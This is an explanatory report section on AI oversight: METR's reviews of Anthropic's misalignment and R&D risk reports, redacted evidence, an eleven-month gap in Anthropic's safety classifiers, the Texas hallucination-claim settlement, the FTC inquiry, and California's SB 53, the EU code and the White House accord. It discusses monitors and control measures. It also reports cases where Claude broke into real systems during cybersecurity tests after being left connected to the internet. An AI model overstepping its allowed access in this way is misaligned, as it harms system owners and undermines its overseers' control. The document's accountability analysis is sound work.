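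## Auditors, regulators and unpublished evidence

A developer's private records can show what outside tests can't, such as which failures its monitoring missed and for how long. Some reviewers see part of these records because the developer agrees to share them, and regulators can demand them by law.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of advanced AI. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of 15 July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. They read the internal version of the report, which Anthropic had published in August with some passages removed. This scenario does not involve misuse, but some of the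 defences are similar to those against misuse, including monitors that read transcripts and classifiers that block actions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably can't do much serious harm without being noticed. It also argues that the bad behaviour Anthropic knows about should cause little damage, and that severe bad behaviour it hasn't discovered is very unlikely. If something did go wrong, the report argues, monitoring and other controls would probably limit the harm.

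METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had withheld, and these examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public still doesn't have them, so it can't judge how large the difference is.

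METR's agreement could soon go out of date, because a model's lack of ability stops being a defence when a more capable model replaces it. The review was also "relatively lightweight", as Jurkovic and colleagues put it, and relied on Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions, which makes the criticism more credible. But a veto can still distort the public record, since readers might never hear of a review that a company blocked.

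### What reviewers may see and publish

METR had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's previous report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. Part of that evidence was a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed, and in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's own tests, and the absence of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating a key field, supported the conclusion better.

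How much a reviewer can conclude depends on access. When METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5 in June, it had API access and a little information from Anthropic. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and said that a more confident assessment would need more time and information. For Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR (2026) did this work unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

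The terms changed again in October. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team and cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. It can still redact confidential details. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, and details of how a misuse safeguard fails could likewise help attackers, but when such evidence is withheld, readers have to take the reviewer's judgement on trust.

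Private evidence can also change the impression an accurate public statement gives. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's public report in August described the boost AI gave its research as significant but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

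Sometimes the developer doesn't know about a failure either. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The gap affected its assessment of known types of chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic concluded that the risk was worse than it had thought. A reviewer who relied on Anthropic's description of its safeguards during those months would also have been wrong. Finding such a gap requires someone to check that the classifiers are running.

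Preparing records for an outsider can reveal a failure before the outsider reads them. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left Claude connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering material for METR in August discovered another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

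Critics doubt that METR is independent enough to act as a check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR called the risk report inadequate a month later, which partly answers the objection about social ties but not the one about authority, since METR can criticise a decision to release a model but can't stop the release.

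### The Pieces Technologies settlement

Regulators have more power than invited reviewers. Under US consumer protection law, a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it, though it doesn't have to publish that basis. A regulator can therefore challenge an accuracy claim for lack of evidence, without first measuring how accurate the product is.

In 2024, Texas challenged a claim about hallucination by Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells software for drafting clinical notes and summaries from patients' records. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software, and the company had announced more than 5.4 million inpatient summaries across its clients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below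 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below one in 100,000, which is the same limit.

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have broken the state's law against deceptive trade practices. That law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024). But the two sides signed an "assurance of voluntary compliance" in September, and Pieces told reporters that the agreement wasn't a financial settlement, according to Healthcare Dive.

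Pieces said in a statement to HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that it believed its stated hallucination rate was accurate. It also said Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement.

The agreement lasts five years, although the Attorney General can end it after one if Pieces asks. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that, in future advertising, Pieces must either disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Disclosure would let a hospital see what counts as a "severe" hallucination, but only the audit would test the advertised rate, and the settlement itself didn't establish the true one.

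By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe hallucinations to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in 100,000. If they found one, they would need to check about 474,000. At five minutes each, 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours. An automated grader would be faster, but its own mistakes could easily outnumber the errors it was meant to find.

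The expected number of errors also depends on whether the rate is per summary or per statement. A rate of one severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 in 5.4 million summaries, but if the rate is per statement and each summary contains 20 statements, it would mean about 1,080. A hospital can't tell which to expect unless the company defines its metric.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

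The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law nationally, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September. Two weeks later, the FTC demanded documents from both companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News and said they concerned potential consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

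Most of what is known about the contents of the FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic comes from one unnamed source, quoted by Axios and summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC could use the marketing materials and internal records to compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew at the time. Evidence that a company had advertised a safeguard after its own logs showed the safeguard failing would support a deception case much better than a jailbreak discovered later.

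On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

As of early December, the FTC doesn't appear to have accused either company of breaking the law, and its demands aren't findings of wrongdoing. The agency normally keeps the material it collects confidential, so the public may learn little unless the agency brings a case or announces a settlement. The reported demands focus on safety incidents rather than hallucination, but the law behind them covers any factual claims that matter to customers, including claims about error rates.

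### Newer duties to provide proof

Three newer sets of rules deal specifically with AI safety. California's SB 53 is a law, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with a law, and the White House accord is a voluntary agreement.

| | Who checks | What they may see | Is hallucination covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | Published safety documents, and internal records if the state investigates or sues | Only if it could contribute to a catastrophe |
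| EU code | The EU's AI Office and independent evaluators | A detailed report for the AI Office; access to the model for the evaluators | Only as a possible source of large-scale risk |
| White House accord | Auditors whom the companies hire | Whatever each company agrees to share | Apparently not |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models or how they manage those risks. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and may not misrepresent whether they follow it. The fine for a violation can reach $1 million. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that honestly overlooked a gap in its classifiers would probably not have broken it.

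SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a biological weapon can qualify, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. SB 53 might therefore not cover a false claim that an assistant refuses to help human hackers, although consumer protection law could still apply.

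SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. Large developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they can disclose that they used none. They must also report serious safety incidents to California's emergency services office, and the law protects employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger. Those employees may be the only people outside management who know that a published claim is wrong.

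The duty to follow a framework also depends on what the company puts in it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a complaint by the safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. Calvin says the compliance framework contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility, but California may find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the main policy.

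Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that could cause large-scale harm. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for evaluators and couldn't find any. Developers must give the evaluators enough access, information and time to do the work. They also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, but the public may see only a summary.

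Every signatory of the code must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code lists a tendency to hallucinate as a characteristic that might contribute to a large-scale risk. An evaluator might therefore examine whether invented facts could worsen one of the four risks, but the code sets no limit on ordinary errors in answers about law or medicine.

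Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. Until it does, a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty under the accord, though it may be embarrassed.

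The six companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). An auditor normally checks a company against an agreed standard, so hiring the auditors first is odd. The companies could still ask them to help prepare for the standards, but an auditor who helps design a control is poorly placed to judge it later.

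Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra worries that the discussion of auditing has moved faster than the science.

This objection is much weaker for hallucination. An auditor with a clear definition, a random sample of real conversations and enough expert reviewers could check an advertised error rate using existing methods. The accord doesn't appear to require the six companies to arrange such a check.
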